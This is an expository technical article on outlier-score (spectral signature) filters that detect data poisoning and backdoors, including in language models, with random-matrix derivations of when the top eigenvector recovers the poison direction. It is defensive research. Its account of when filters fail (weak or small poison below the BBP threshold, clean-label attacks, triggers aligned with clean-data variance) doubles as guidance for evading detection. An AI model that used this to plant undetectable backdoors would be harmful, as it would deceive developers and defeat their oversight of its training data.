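# How eigenvector overlap above the BBP threshold predicts the accuracy of outlier-score filters for poisoned data

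## Poisoned data, outlier scores and how a filter is judged

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker adds altered examples to a machine-learning model's training set, and the model learns something from them that its developers never intended. Some defences try to find and delete the altered examples before a final training run. A common method treats every example as a point in a high-dimensional space, finds the direction in which the points vary most, and deletes the points that lie farthest out along it. The defender has to estimate that direction from the contaminated data, so the method works only as well as the estimate matches the direction that separates altered examples from unaltered ones. Random matrix theory, the branch of probability that studies large random matrices, gives an exact formula for how closely the two directions match in idealised data.

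The US standards institute, NIST (2025), defines poisoning as any adversarial attack during the training stage, and dates the first known case to 2006, an attack on software that generated signatures for computer worms. Some poisoning makes a model worse at everything, and its developers will usually notice the drop in accuracy. A backdoor is harder to spot because the model behaves normally until a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in its input. Gu and colleagues proposed the first backdoor attack, BadNets, in 2017. They added a small patch, the trigger, to some of the training images and changed the labels of those images to a target class. The trained classifier then put any image with the patch into that class.

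An attacker can backdoor a model with very few poisoned training examples. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) reports experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs with 5,000 training images for each of ten labels. As few as 250 corrupted training images made a network misclassify more than 90% of the test images that carried the trigger. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that 250 poisoned documents backdoored language models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, all trained from scratch. Those documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), poisoning 0.1% of a model's pretraining data produced a backdoor that survived later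 training on clean data and left behaviour on ordinary inputs unchanged. Tests on clean inputs will miss a backdoor like this, which is a reason to examine the training data itself.

### Inside the network, one label at a time

A neural network passes an input through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers. The list from a chosen layer is the network's representation of that input. A representation with d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space. The defender trains a network on the suspect data, including the backdoored examples, and then records each example's representation at one of the later layers.

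Tran and colleagues tried working on the raw images, but the signal was too weak to detect because photographs of birds differ from one another in so many ways that one altered pixel makes little difference. A trigger that always comes with the same label is an excellent predictor of that label, so training amplifies it, and by the later layers of the network the triggered images are well separated from the rest.

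Poisoned images sit apart from other images with the same label, so the defender examines one label at a time. Suppose the attacker puts a trigger on pictures of planes and labels them "bird". The images labelled "bird" now form two groups, a large one of real birds and a small one of doctored planes. The same planes would be much harder to find across the whole training set. The network is trained to separate the ten classes, so the largest differences would be between classes. The poison would also be more dilute. The poisoned share, ε, is the fraction of poisoned points among all points with a given label. If an attacker adds 250 images to the 5,000 real birds, ε is 250/5,250, or 4.8%, but the same 250 images make up only 0.5% of the full training set. A defender who doesn't know which label the attacker chose has to repeat the procedure for each label. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in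 Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) describes the same label-by-label procedure for models of computer code.

### The direction of greatest variance

Take n points x₁, …, xₙ, all with the same label. Their mean x̄ is the average point, the centre of the cloud. Their sample covariance is the d × d matrix

Σ̂ = [(x₁ − x̄)(x₁ − x̄)ᵀ + … + (xₙ − x̄)(xₙ − x̄)ᵀ] / (n − 1).

This matrix records how much the cloud spreads in every direction. For a vector u of length 1, uᵀΣ̂u is the variance of the points along u, meaning the variance of their projections onto that direction. An eigenvector of Σ̂ is a vector v that the matrix stretches without turning, so that Σ̂v = λv. The factor λ is its eigenvalue, which equals the variance along v when v has length 1. The top eigenvector is the one with the largest eigenvalue. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026) show in *Mathematics of Data Science* that no other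 direction has a larger variance. Statisticians call it the first principal component, a term from a method that dates back to Karl Pearson in 1901.

In two dimensions, a data set can be drawn as dots on a sheet of paper. If the cloud of dots is round, the variance is the same in every direction and no eigenvector stands out. If the cloud is a tilted ellipse, the top eigenvector points along the long axis and the other eigenvector points along the short one, at a right angle to it. Data made up of a large round cloud and a small round cloud some way off to its upper right also have a long axis, which runs along the line between the two centres, even though neither cloud has one by itself.

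The filter exploits this. The outlier score of a point is its squared projection on the top eigenvector, measured from the mean:

score(xᵢ) = ((xᵢ − x̄)·v)², with v of length 1.

The score uses a square because the sign of v is arbitrary. If v is an eigenvector then so is −v, so the defender can't tell from the calculation which side the poison is on. Some recent work, such as *SCRUB-FL* (2026), keeps the sign and flags only points far above the mean, which assumes that v already points towards the poison. Squaring avoids that assumption, but it also gives high scores to clean points far out on the opposite side.

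### The two-group model

Predicting how well such scores work requires a model of the data. The simplest useful model has two round clouds of points. Clean points follow the distribution N(0, σ²I), which is bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ in each of the d directions, centred on the origin. Poisoned points follow N(Δ, σ²I), the same noise centred on Δ. A fraction ε of the points is poisoned. The separation, s = ‖Δ‖/σ, is the distance between the two centres in units of σ.

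The mean of the mixture is εΔ. The clean centre therefore lies at −εΔ from the overall mean and the poisoned centre at (1 − ε)Δ. Each group contributes its own noise plus the square of its offset, weighted by its share:

Σ = (1 − ε)(σ²I + ε²ΔΔᵀ) + ε(σ²I + (1 − ε)²ΔΔᵀ)

Σ = σ²I + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ.

The second line follows because (1 − ε)ε² + ε(1 − ε)² = ε(1 − ε). Σ, without the hat, is the true covariance of the mixture, which the defender would get from unlimited data.

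The eigenvectors are now easy to read off. Any direction at a right angle to Δ has variance σ², exactly as if there were no poison. Along Δ the variance is σ²(1 + ℓ), where

ℓ = ε(1 − ε)s²

is the spike strength, the extra variance that the poisoned group adds, in units of σ². So the poison raises one eigenvalue and leaves the others alone, and the eigenvector that goes with it is the separating direction. With 5% poison and a separation of 5, ℓ is 0.0475 × 25, or about 1.19, and the variance along Δ is 2.19 times the variance in any other direction. Distance matters more than numbers here: doubling s quadruples ℓ, while doubling a small ε only about doubles it.

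Tran and colleagues also tried two scores that are faster to compute on the same representations, the length of each vector and its projection on a random direction. Neither separated the groups well enough, and the model explains why. With d = 500 and s = 5, a random direction captures on average only 1/500 of the squared separation, which leaves a typical gap of about 0.2 standard deviations between the groups. Squared length from the mean includes the whole offset, roughly 22σ² for a poisoned point, but it also includes the noise from all 500 directions, which varies by about 32σ² from one clean point to the next. Along Δ the gap is the full 5 standard deviations, which is why the defender needs this particular direction.

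Real representations are not two round clouds. The general identity, which Tran and colleagues derive for any two groups with finite covariances, is

Σ = (1 − ε)Σ_clean + εΣ_poisoned + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ,

and if the clean points vary strongly in some direction of their own, the top eigenvector may follow that direction instead of Δ. Still, their measurements on CIFAR-10 look a lot like a single spike. Without poison, the three largest singular values for the bird images (a measure of spread along the three leading directions) were 1,194, 1,116 and 968. With the doctored planes included they were 1,613, 1,207 and 1,130. The old first and second values reappear almost unchanged in second and third place, and a new one sits on top. Poisoned cars among the cats gave the same pattern, with a new value of 1,884 above an old maximum of 1,017.

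The model describes attacks less well when they are designed to keep Δ small. In a clean-label attack the poisoned examples carry their correct label, so no planes are labelled as birds. NIST cites malware classifiers on which filters of this kind failed against such attacks. It also notes that cleaning the training data works better when the attacker controls a fairly large fraction of it. One reason is that, in the formula for ℓ, a smaller ε gives a weaker spike at a fixed separation.

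### Precision and recall

A filter can err by keeping poisoned points or by removing clean ones. Recall is the fraction of poisoned points that the filter removes. Precision is the fraction of removed points that are poisoned.

Suppose 1,000 points carry the label "bird" and 50 of them are poisoned. The defender usually removes one and a half times as many points as there are poisons, so here the 75 points with the highest outlier scores are removed. Of these 75, 40 are poisoned.

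| | Removed | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Clean | 35 | 915 | 950 |
| Total | 75 | 925 | 1,000 |

Recall is 40/50, or 80%, and precision is 40/75, or 53%. This is much better than chance, since picking 75 points at random would remove fewer than four poisons on average, for a recall of 7.5% and a precision of 5%. Accuracy would hide the filter's value because clean points are so common. The filter treats 955 of the 1,000 points correctly, but removing nothing would still get 950 right.

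Recall usually matters more than precision for safety, because a filter that misses too many poisoned examples may leave the backdoor working. Low precision removes clean training data, here 35 images out of 950, and most training sets can spare that many. Recall does not need to be perfect, though. In the experiments of Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents planted the backdoor reliably, but 100 did not. If a filter with 60% recall had existed for those documents, it would have reduced the 250 to 100.

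### Estimating the direction from contaminated data

The result above, one raised eigenvalue with Δ as its eigenvector, holds for the true covariance Σ, but the defender only has Σ̂, computed from n points. If the dimension d stays fixed while n grows, Σ̂ approaches Σ and the difference stops mattering. Bandeira and colleagues explain why it still matters when d is comparable to n, as it often is with modern data. The effect depends on the aspect ratio, γ = d/n. They draw 1,000 points in 500 dimensions, so that γ is 0.5, from a distribution whose true covariance eigenvalues all equal 1. The sample eigenvalues nevertheless spread out, up to about 2.9 in theory, and an analyst could easily mistake the largest for real structure.

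For the poisoned birds, by comparison, the true variance along Δ is 2.19σ² at 5% poison and a separation of 5. In 500 dimensions, noise alone would produce larger sample eigenvalues.

Tran and colleagues prove a guarantee for finite samples, but only under strong conditions. The number of points must be at least of order d·log n/ε, and the squared distance between the centres must be at least 10σ²/ε. With 5% poison, the second condition requires a separation of about 14 and a spike strength of 9.5, eight times the value in the example. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and the guarantee gives no prediction for weaker poison.

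But for weaker poison, the filter's accuracy depends almost entirely on how close the eigenvector is to the true direction, Δ. In the basic model with 5% poison and a separation of 5, a defender who knew Δ would find about 99% of the poisons among the 75 highest scores. A random direction in 500 dimensions would catch about 8%. A real filter falls between these, depending on the squared overlap q, which is the squared cosine of the angle between the top sample eigenvector and Δ. How large is q when the defender has to compute the eigenvector from the same finite, contaminated data that the filter is meant to clean?

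## From the 1990s to 2012: how closely a sample eigenvector follows the true one

When d is fixed and n grows, q tends to 1. Nadler (2008), in *Finite sample approximation results for principal component analysis*, traces this classical result to Girshick, Lawley and Anderson, who studied Gaussian data between 1939 and 1963. When d and n grow together with γ fixed, q tends to a value below 1, which is 0 if the spike is weak enough.

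For a single spike in round noise of variance 1, Lawley's 1956 correction for finite samples puts the average top eigenvalue near (1 + ℓ)(1 + (d − 1)/(nℓ)). Nadler noticed that this is also the exact limit when d and n grow together, because the further terms in Lawley's expansion cancel. The formula can't hold for every spike, though, because it goes to infinity as ℓ shrinks to zero, while the sample eigenvalues of pure noise stay bounded. Marčenko and Pastur showed in 1967 that these eigenvalues fill the range from (1 − √γ)² to (1 + √γ)² when d is smaller than n. Weak spikes must therefore behave differently, and the classical expansion doesn't show how.

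### Retarded learning and the BBP theorem

Statistical physicists were the first to study how closely a sample eigenvector follows the true one. In 1994, Biehl and Mietzner, and separately Watkin and Nadal, published calculations of what an algorithm can learn about a hidden direction from unlabelled examples. Reimann, Van den Broeck and Bex continued this work in 1996. According to Nadler, the 1994 results came from the replica method, a technique for averaging over randomness in disordered materials.

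The method is still in use, and Casaburi and Vivo (2026) explain it clearly in *Eigenvalue Crossings and Discontinuous BBP Transitions in Spiked Euclidean Random Matrices*. It assigns an energy to every vector of a given length, with lower energy in directions of larger variance, so only the top eigenvector remains at zero temperature. Averaging over the random data then requires the average of a logarithm, which is hard to compute. Physicists instead take several copies of the system that share the same data, find a formula that holds for any whole number of copies, and let that number go to zero. This last step isn't rigorous, but it often gives correct answers.

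The overlap q stays at zero until n exceeds a threshold of d/ℓ², and then starts to grow. Physicists called this delay retarded learning. With 500 dimensions and a spike strength of 0.2, the top eigenvector of the first 12,500 points carries essentially no information about the true direction. In terms of the aspect ratio γ, the condition n > d/ℓ² is the same as ℓ > √γ.

In 2001, Johnstone proposed the spiked model to describe data in which a few sample eigenvalues are much larger than the rest. One of his examples was 162 recordings of men pronouncing the speech sound "dcl", each measured at 256 points. In the spiked model, all true eigenvalues equal 1 except for a small fixed number of larger ones, and Johnstone asked how large those must be before they show up in the sample. The two-group model of poisoned data is a spiked model with one spike.

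Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2005), in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, proved that for complex Gaussian data, where exact formulas are available, the largest sample eigenvalue separates from the rest if and only if some spike is stronger than √γ. Below the threshold, its random fluctuations shrink like n^(−2/3) and follow the same law as in pure noise. Above it, they are larger, of order n^(−1/2), and for a single spike they follow a bell curve. The theorem covers only eigenvalues, and the same threshold was still a conjecture for real-valued data. Baik and colleagues wrote that they did "not have an intuitive reason yet" for the critical value.

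In 2006, Baik and Silverstein extended the eigenvalue result to non-Gaussian data. Paul proved the eigenvector result for real Gaussian data in 2007. *Asymptotics of ultra-high-dimensional generalized spiked sample covariance matrix* (Seo, 2026) describes the top sample eigenvector as concentrating on a cone around the true direction. Its angle to that direction is nearly fixed, but it can point anywhere around the cone.

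Nadler then gave a short proof by linear algebra. He assumed Gaussian noise but allowed the signal to be any random variable with mean zero, variance 1 and a finite fourth moment. This includes the signal in poisoned data, which is a two-valued label. At 5% poison, the label has a large but finite fourth moment of about 18 once centred and scaled to variance 1. Nadler did not subtract the sample mean, but Bloemendal, Knowles and colleagues (2015) showed in *On the principal components of sample covariance matrices* that subtracting it makes no difference in the limit.

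Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi extended the theory to more general noise. Their earlier paper, *The eigenvalues and eigenvectors of finite, low rank perturbations of large random matrices* (2009), treats symmetric matrices. *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations of large rectangular random matrices* (2011, final version January 2012) treats a data table directly. It allows almost any spread of noise singular values, provided that the signal's direction has no special relation to the noise, and gives the overlap for the singular vectors over dimensions and over data points.

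### Deriving the top eigenvalue

The heuristic derivation below follows the outline of Nadler's argument. We use units where σ = 1 and rotate the coordinates so that the first axis runs along Δ. The sample covariance matrix then has three parts.

When the first axis points along Δ, the sample covariance matrix has the sample variance in that direction, which is close to 1 + ℓ, as its first diagonal entry. The other d − 1 coordinates contain only noise, and rotating them makes their block a diagonal matrix whose entries are the sample eigenvalues of pure noise, μ₂, …, μ_d. The rest of the first row and column consists of the sample covariances b_j between a point's position along Δ and its position along the jth noise direction. The true covariances are zero, but in a finite sample each b_j is random, with mean square (1 + ℓ)μ_j/n.

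Now look for an eigenvector of the form (1, w₂, …, w_d) with eigenvalue λ. Row j of the eigenvector equation is b_j + μ_j w_j = λw_j, so

w_j = b_j/(λ − μ_j).

The first row gives

λ = 1 + ℓ + Σ b_j²/(λ − μ_j).

With many dimensions, replacing each b_j² by its mean changes the sum very little. Write T(λ) for the average of μ/(λ − μ) over the noise eigenvalues. Since there are about γn of them,

λ = (1 + ℓ)(1 + γT(λ)).  (A)

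Chance covariances with the noise push the sample eigenvalue λ above the true variance 1 + ℓ, and they push it further when λ is closer to the noise eigenvalues.

To find T, apply the same reasoning to data without poison. If W is the covariance matrix of pure noise, then inverting λI − W block by block gives a first diagonal entry of 1/(λ − 1 − γT), with the same sum as before but ℓ = 0. No coordinate is special in pure noise, so every diagonal entry is close to this value. Their average is also the average of 1/(λ − μ), which equals (1 + T)/λ. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives

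λ = (1 + 1/T)(1 + γT).  (B)

Physicists call this removal of a single coordinate the cavity method, and Baron (2026), in *Random matrix theory*, uses it to teach most of the classic results of the field. Comparing (A) with (B) shows that T = 1/ℓ, and therefore

λ = (1 + ℓ)(1 + γ/ℓ).

The threshold comes from the same two equations. Expanding (B) gives λ = 1 + γ + 1/T + γT. The right side is smallest at T = 1/√γ, where it equals (1 + √γ)², the upper edge of the noise. T is largest there and falls as λ increases. At the edge, the left side of (A) is (1 + √γ)² and the right side is (1 + ℓ)(1 + √γ). As λ increases from the edge, the left side grows and the right side shrinks, so the two can become equal only if the right side is larger at the edge, which means ℓ > √γ. This supplies the intuition that was missing in 2005. Noise can multiply the variance along Δ by at most 1 + √γ, and the result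 must exceed (1 + √γ)² to lie outside the noise. For a weaker spike there is no solution outside the noise, and the top eigenvalue stays at the edge.

In the example of 5% poison at a separation of 5, with 1,000 points in 500 dimensions, the formula puts the poison's sample eigenvalue at 3.11. This is just above 2.91, the upper limit for sample eigenvalues produced by noise alone, even though the true variance along Δ is only 2.19. The true variance only has to exceed 1 + √0.5, or 1.71, for the poison's sample eigenvalue to lie outside the noise.

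### Deriving the overlap

The eigenvector (1, w₂, …, w_d) has its first entry along Δ, so the squared cosine of its angle to Δ is

q = 1/(1 + Σ w_j²).

Replacing b_j² by its mean again turns Σ w_j² into γ(1 + ℓ) times the average of μ/(λ − μ)². That average is the rate at which T falls as λ increases. By (B), λ changes with T at the rate γ − 1/T², which is −(ℓ² − γ) at T = 1/ℓ, so T falls at the rate 1/(ℓ² − γ). Hence

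1/q = 1 + γ(1 + ℓ)/(ℓ² − γ),

q = (1 − γ/ℓ²)/(1 + γ/ℓ) for ℓ > √γ, and q = 0 otherwise.

Monasson and Villamaina (2015), in *Estimating the principal components of correlation matrices from all their empirical eigenvectors*, derive the same formula from the fact that the squared cosines between Δ and all d sample eigenvectors sum to 1. They calculate the total for the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues lie inside the noise range, then subtract it from 1 to get the squared cosine for the top eigenvector.

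For a strong spike and many more points than dimensions, the misalignment 1 − q is roughly γ/ℓ, so doubling the number of points about halves it. Close to the threshold, q changes much faster, falling steeply but continuously to zero. For the 1,000 points in 500 dimensions, q is 0.45, an angle of about 48 degrees. With 5,000 points, q would be 0.86 and the angle about 22 degrees.

### The overlap on the side of the data points

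The filter needs to sort points, so it also matters how well their projections match the true groups. If the centred points are the rows of an n × d matrix, its top left singular vector has one entry per point, proportional to that point's projection on the top eigenvector. The true labels form another vector with n entries, with one value for poisoned points and another for clean ones, centred and scaled to unit length. p is the squared cosine of the angle between these two vectors.

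In the basic model p follows from q by exchanging rows and columns. The table is a weak pattern plus independent noise, whichever way up one reads it. Treating the d columns as the points and the n rows as the dimensions turns the aspect ratio into 1/γ and the spike strength into ℓ/γ. Putting these into the formula for q gives

p = (ℓ² − γ)/(ℓ(ℓ + 1)) for ℓ > √γ, and p = 0 otherwise,

which is the limit that Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi prove. The threshold is the same from both sides.

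The two overlaps can differ a lot. As the number of points grows in a fixed number of dimensions, q tends to 1 but p tends only to ℓ/(1 + ℓ), because each point still has its own noise along Δ. When dimensions far outnumber points, p is larger than q. For example, with 500 points in 50,000 dimensions (γ = 100) and a spike strength of 30, q is only 0.21 but p is 0.86. The eigenvector lies 63 degrees from Δ because it partly fits the noise in these particular points, but it still separates the two groups among them.

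The table below gives the limiting values for γ = 0.1, which corresponds to, for example, 5,000 points in 500 dimensions. The threshold is √0.1, or 0.316, and the upper edge of the noise eigenvalues is 1.73σ².

| Spike strength ℓ | Separation s needed at 5% poison | Top eigenvalue, in units of σ² | q | Angle to Δ | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2.1 | 1.73 | 0 | 90° | 0 |
| 0.35 | 2.7 | 1.74 | 0.14 | 68° | 0.05 |
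| 0.40 | 2.9 | 1.75 | 0.30 | 57° | 0.11 |
| 0.50 | 3.2 | 1.80 | 0.50 | 45° | 0.20 |
| 1.00 | 4.6 | 2.20 | 0.82 | 25° | 0.45 |
| 1.19 | 5.0 | 2.37 | 0.86 | 22° | 0.50 |
| 2.00 | 6.5 | 3.15 | 0.93 | 16° | 0.65 |
| 5.00 | 10.3 | 6.12 | 0.98 | 9° | 0.83 |
| 10.00 | 14.5 | 11.11 | 0.99 | 6° | 0.91 |

Just above the threshold, q rises quickly, from zero at a separation of 2.6 to one half at 3.2. The finite-sample guarantee of Tran and colleagues required a spike strength of about 9.5, so it covers only the bottom of the table.

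When the poisoned share is small, the condition ℓ > √γ also sets a minimum number of poisoned points, roughly √(dn)/s². At a separation of 5, with 5,000 points in 500 dimensions, that is about 64. Doubling the data set to 10,000 points raises it to about 90. Extra clean data therefore lowers the share of poisoned points at which the top eigenvector starts to respond, but raises the number an attacker can add before that happens.

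### Estimating ℓ and q from the data

A defender doesn't know ℓ, but can see the top eigenvalue. Let y be that eigenvalue divided by σ². The formula y = 1 + γ + ℓ + γ/ℓ is a quadratic equation in ℓ, and the root above the threshold is

ℓ = ½[y − 1 − γ + √((y − 1 − γ)² − 4γ)].

The average of the other d − 1 eigenvalues is a reasonable estimate of σ². If y is 1.80 and γ is 0.1, the square root equals 0.3, so ℓ and q are both 0.5. When y is below the noise edge, the equation has no real solution, and the data are consistent with any spike below the threshold or with no spike.

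This estimate of q is sensitive to small errors in σ² near the threshold. If the defender's σ² is off by up to 2% in either direction, the estimate can fall anywhere from 0.38 to 0.57. The same error would hardly change the estimate for a top eigenvalue of 6.12.

The inversion also assumes round noise, which real representations don't have. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi supply a more general equation that uses the observed spread of the noise instead. Let λ be the top eigenvalue of the sample covariance matrix, and let A be the average of 1/(λ − λ_j) over its other eigenvalues. Let B be the same average for the n × n matrix of inner products between centred points, divided by n, which has the same nonzero eigenvalues but a different number of zeros. Then

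ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² ≈ 1/(λAB),

with no need to know σ. The slope of the same expression gives q. Hachem and colleagues built an estimation algorithm on these relations. It still requires that Δ has no special relation to the directions in which the clean data vary most, and a defender has little way to check that. A network may well represent a trigger along directions that it already uses heavily for clean images.

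### What finite samples do to the threshold

In any finite data set, the transition is blurred. Bloemendal and colleagues explain the width of the blurred zone as follows. Let ℓ = √γ(1 + h), where h is the relative distance from the threshold. The formula for the top eigenvalue then puts it about √γ·h² above the noise edge. The largest noise eigenvalue fluctuates by an amount of order K^(−2/3), where K is the smaller of d and n, so the spike becomes visible once h² exceeds K^(−2/3), or equivalently once h exceeds K^(−1/3). This minimum h shrinks very slowly as K grows and is still 0.13 at K = 500. At γ = 0.1, the blurred zone therefore runs from a spike strength of about 0.28 to about 0.36, up to a constant factor. The second row of the table, where q is 0.14, falls inside this zone, so individual data sets could depart considerably from that value.

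Bao and Wang (2020) showed in *Eigenvector distribution in the critical regime of BBP transition* that the eigenvector's squared overlap in this zone is random and of order N^(−1/3), where N is the size of the matrix. A randomly chosen direction would have a squared overlap of order 1/N, so the eigenvector contains some information at the threshold. They proved this for spiked Gaussian Hermitian matrices, whose mirror-image entries are complex conjugates of each other, and they expect the same behaviour for complex sample covariance matrices. Their method doesn't cover the real-valued case, which is harder and is the one that matters for filters.

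In a single data set the overlap can also collapse suddenly. Nadler simulated 50 points in 200 dimensions with a fixed signal and steadily increased the noise. The overlap declined smoothly until the noise level σ reached about 1.85, then fell sharply. At that point the spike strength was about 2.3, somewhat above the limiting threshold of 2. The signal's eigenvalue had dropped below the largest noise eigenvalue, and the top eigenvector switched to a random direction.

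Nadler's other simulation is perhaps more worrying for a defender. It used 600 dimensions and a spike strength of 4, and he increased the number of points step by step. The limiting threshold is 38 points. At 77 points, about twice that number, the two leading eigenvalues briefly changed places, and the overlap dropped sharply before recovering to a cosine of about 0.5. Nadler concluded that resampling methods need care with weak signals, because the leading eigenvector may be noise in some subsamples.

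Well above the blurred zone, the behaviour is much more regular. Bao, Ding and colleagues derived the joint distribution of the outlying eigenvalues and the projections of their eigenvectors in *Statistical inference for principal components of spiked covariance matrices* (2020), for real-valued data that need not be Gaussian. They used it to build tests of whether the true spike points in a given direction.

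Below the threshold, the data still contain information about Δ, but it is spread across many eigenvectors. Monasson and Villamaina calculated that the eigenvectors inside the noise range each overlap only slightly with the true direction but together carry substantial information about it, with those near the upper edge contributing most. Using this information requires some prior knowledge of the direction, so a defender who knows nothing about Δ can't use it. In their 80-dimensional simulations, Monasson and Villamaina knew that the true direction had a few large entries and searched for a combination of all the eigenvectors with that property. This recovered the direction better than the top eigenvector alone did, even below the threshold.

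### Uneven noise and sudden jumps

Noise with unequal variances makes weak spikes harder to find. Nadler extended the calculation to Gaussian data in which each noise direction has its own variance ρ. The total variance α along the spike must then exceed a critical value α*, at which γ times the average of (ρ/(α* − ρ))² equals 1. When every variance is 1, α* reduces to 1 + √γ, which is 1.32 for γ = 0.1. If half the directions instead have a variance of 0.5 and the other half 1.5, the average variance is still 1, but α* rises to 1.84, almost entirely because of the directions with the higher variance.

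Seo allows both uneven noise and a dimension that grows much faster than the number of points, as a fixed power of n greater than 1. Earlier results had covered these two complications separately, and Bloemendal and colleagues allowed very high dimension but only with round noise. In Seo's setting, spikes have to grow like √γ to be visible. Seo proves the limits for spikes clearly above the threshold and expects a transition zone of width n^(−1/3), as in the other models. In the round-noise formulas, if ℓ is a fixed multiple c of √γ and γ becomes very large, q shrinks towards zero while p approaches 1 − 1/c², so a sample eigenvector nearly perpendicular to the true one can still sort the points.

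In all these models the overlap rises continuously from zero because of how the density of noise eigenvalues falls off at its upper edge. Usually the density falls to zero like a square root, which gives T an infinite slope at the edge, so q starts from zero. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi prove that the overlap vanishes below the threshold when the density falls no faster than linearly. Casaburi and Vivo review more recent work on matrices where it falls faster. In those matrices the overlap jumps from zero to a positive value at the threshold and varies widely between samples of finite size.

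Their own paper studies a different cause of jumps, in noise matrices whose entries depend on the positions of random points in space, for example through the distances between them. These matrices have isolated large eigenvalues even without a signal. The top eigenvector can therefore follow the noise while a lower-ranked one already follows the signal. The top eigenvector's overlap with the signal jumps when the signal's eigenvalue exceeds the largest one from the noise.

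The same thing can happen in the spiked model if the clean data have a spike of their own. Suppose γ is 0.1 and the clean images have a spike of strength 1 in a direction at a right angle to Δ, perhaps from light to dark backgrounds. While the poison's spike strength is below 1, the top eigenvector lies close to the background direction, and its squared overlap with Δ is essentially zero. When the poison's strength passes 1, that squared overlap jumps to 0.82. At a strength of 0.9, the poison is far above the BBP threshold and the second eigenvector has a squared overlap of 0.79 with Δ. But a filter that uses only the top eigenvector would score the images by their backgrounds.

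## 2010 to 2022: from the overlap to the distribution of scores

The squared overlap q measures how closely the top eigenvector v aligns with the true poison direction, but a filter's accuracy depends on how well the poisoned and clean points separate when projected onto v. The score gap g measures this separation as the distance between the two groups' mean projections, in standard deviations of the projected noise.

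The easiest case is a fresh point, one that played no part in computing v. Its noise is independent of v. In units where σ = 1, round noise has standard deviation 1 along every direction, so it also has standard deviation 1 along v, however badly v is aligned. The group means differ by Δ·v, which is s times the cosine of the angle between v and Δ (taking the sign of v that points towards the poison). Hence

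g = s√q.

Misalignment of the eigenvector reduces the gap between the mean scores of clean and poisoned points without increasing the noise. With 5% poison at a separation of 5, and 1,000 points in 500 dimensions, the squared overlap q is 0.45 and the gap g is 3.37. Increasing the number of points to 5,000 raises q to 0.86 and g to 4.63.

### The points behind the eigenvector

A filter scores the training points, which are the same points it used to compute v. Their noise is not independent of v, because v is a weighted sum of these points and each one pulls it slightly towards itself. In the basic model, this dependence does not make the ranking worse.

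Let u be the left singular vector, which lists the training projections scaled to unit length, and let a be the centred label vector of unit length. The squared cosine of the angle between them is p, so

u = √p·a + √(1 − p)·w,

where w is a unit vector at a right angle to a. To find out where w points, rotate the noise in the n-dimensional space of points, keeping the label vector and the all-ones vector fixed. Independent Gaussian noise has the same distribution after any rotation, and the label pattern hasn't moved, so the rotated data table is exactly as likely as the original. Its top left singular vector is the rotated u. All directions for w that this kind of rotation can reach must therefore be equally likely. Löffler, Zhang and Zhou (2019), in *Optimality of Spectral Clustering in the Gaussian Mixture Model*, prove a general version of this, for any fixed number of signals, and show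 that w is also independent of the label part of u.

The entries of a random unit vector in about n dimensions behave like independent normal variables with standard deviation 1/√n. The entries of a take two values, which differ by 1/√(nε(1 − ε)). Dividing the gap between the groups in u by the noise in u gives

g² = p / ((1 − p)ε(1 − ε)).

The formula for p implies that p/(1 − p) = (ℓ² − γ)/(ℓ + γ), which equals ℓq. Since ℓ = ε(1 − ε)s², the right-hand side is s²q, so g = s√q again. For the 1,000 points in 500 dimensions, p is 0.35, and the formula gives the same gap of 3.37.

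### Stretched and shrunken projections

The gap is the same for training points and fresh points when measured in units of noise, but the units differ. Leaving out one point shows why. Let x be a centred training point with projection t = x·v, and let S₋ be the sample covariance matrix without it. Up to negligible corrections, Σ̂ = S₋ + xxᵀ/n, so the eigenvector equation Σ̂v = λv becomes

(λI − S₋)v = (t/n)x, or v = (t/n)(λI − S₋)⁻¹x.

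Now split t into contributions from the eigenvectors of S₋. The top one, v₋, is almost identical to v, and its contribution is close to x·v₋, the projection that x would have had as a fresh point. In the other d − 1 directions x is essentially pure noise with variance 1, so together they contribute tγ times the average of 1/(λ − μ) over the noise eigenvalues μ. The derivation of the top eigenvalue gave this average as (1 + T)/λ with T = 1/ℓ, which simplifies to 1/(ℓ + γ). So

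t = x·v₋ + tγ/(ℓ + γ), and therefore t = (1 + γ/ℓ)(x·v₋).

Each training projection is the corresponding fresh projection multiplied by the same factor, 1 + γ/ℓ. This scales signal and noise equally, so the ranking is as good as on fresh points.

However, a cut-off chosen on the training data does not carry over to new data. In the example with 1,000 points, where the factor is 1.42, removing points with projections above 3.5 catches 77% of the poison in the training data but only 38% in a new batch scored with the same v. For the new batch, the defender should divide the cut-off by 1.42, or by 2.02 if it applies to the outlier score, which is the squared projection. A filter that removes a fixed number of the highest-scoring points from the data set it analysed needs no correction, because it uses only the ranking.

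Statisticians described the same effect as shrinkage in the scores of new points. Lee, Zou and Wright (2010), in *Convergence and Prediction of Principal Component Scores in High-Dimensional Settings*, wanted to place new patients or research subjects on axes computed from an earlier sample. Their scores are plain projections, without the square. They proved that the typical size of a new subject's score, divided by that of a training subject, tends to ℓ/(ℓ + γ), the reciprocal of the stretching factor. New scores are smaller because the top sample eigenvector v maximises the variance of the training points, so their variance along v is at least as large as along the true direction Δ. New points vary most along Δ, and therefore less along v. In the example with 1,000 points, the variance is 3.11 for training points along v, 2.19 along Δ, and 1.54 for new points along v.

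The researchers checked the formula on genetic data from 178 people, 101 of northern and western European ancestry and 77 from Tuscany, with 100,183 markers each, so γ is about 563. The formula gave a shrinkage factor of 0.325. Removing one person at a time and projecting them onto the axis computed from the others gave 0.319. A person projected this way would therefore land about three times closer to the centre than if they were part of the sample. The agreement is good for real data, though the researchers had first thinned out strongly correlated markers, which brings the data closer to the spiked model.

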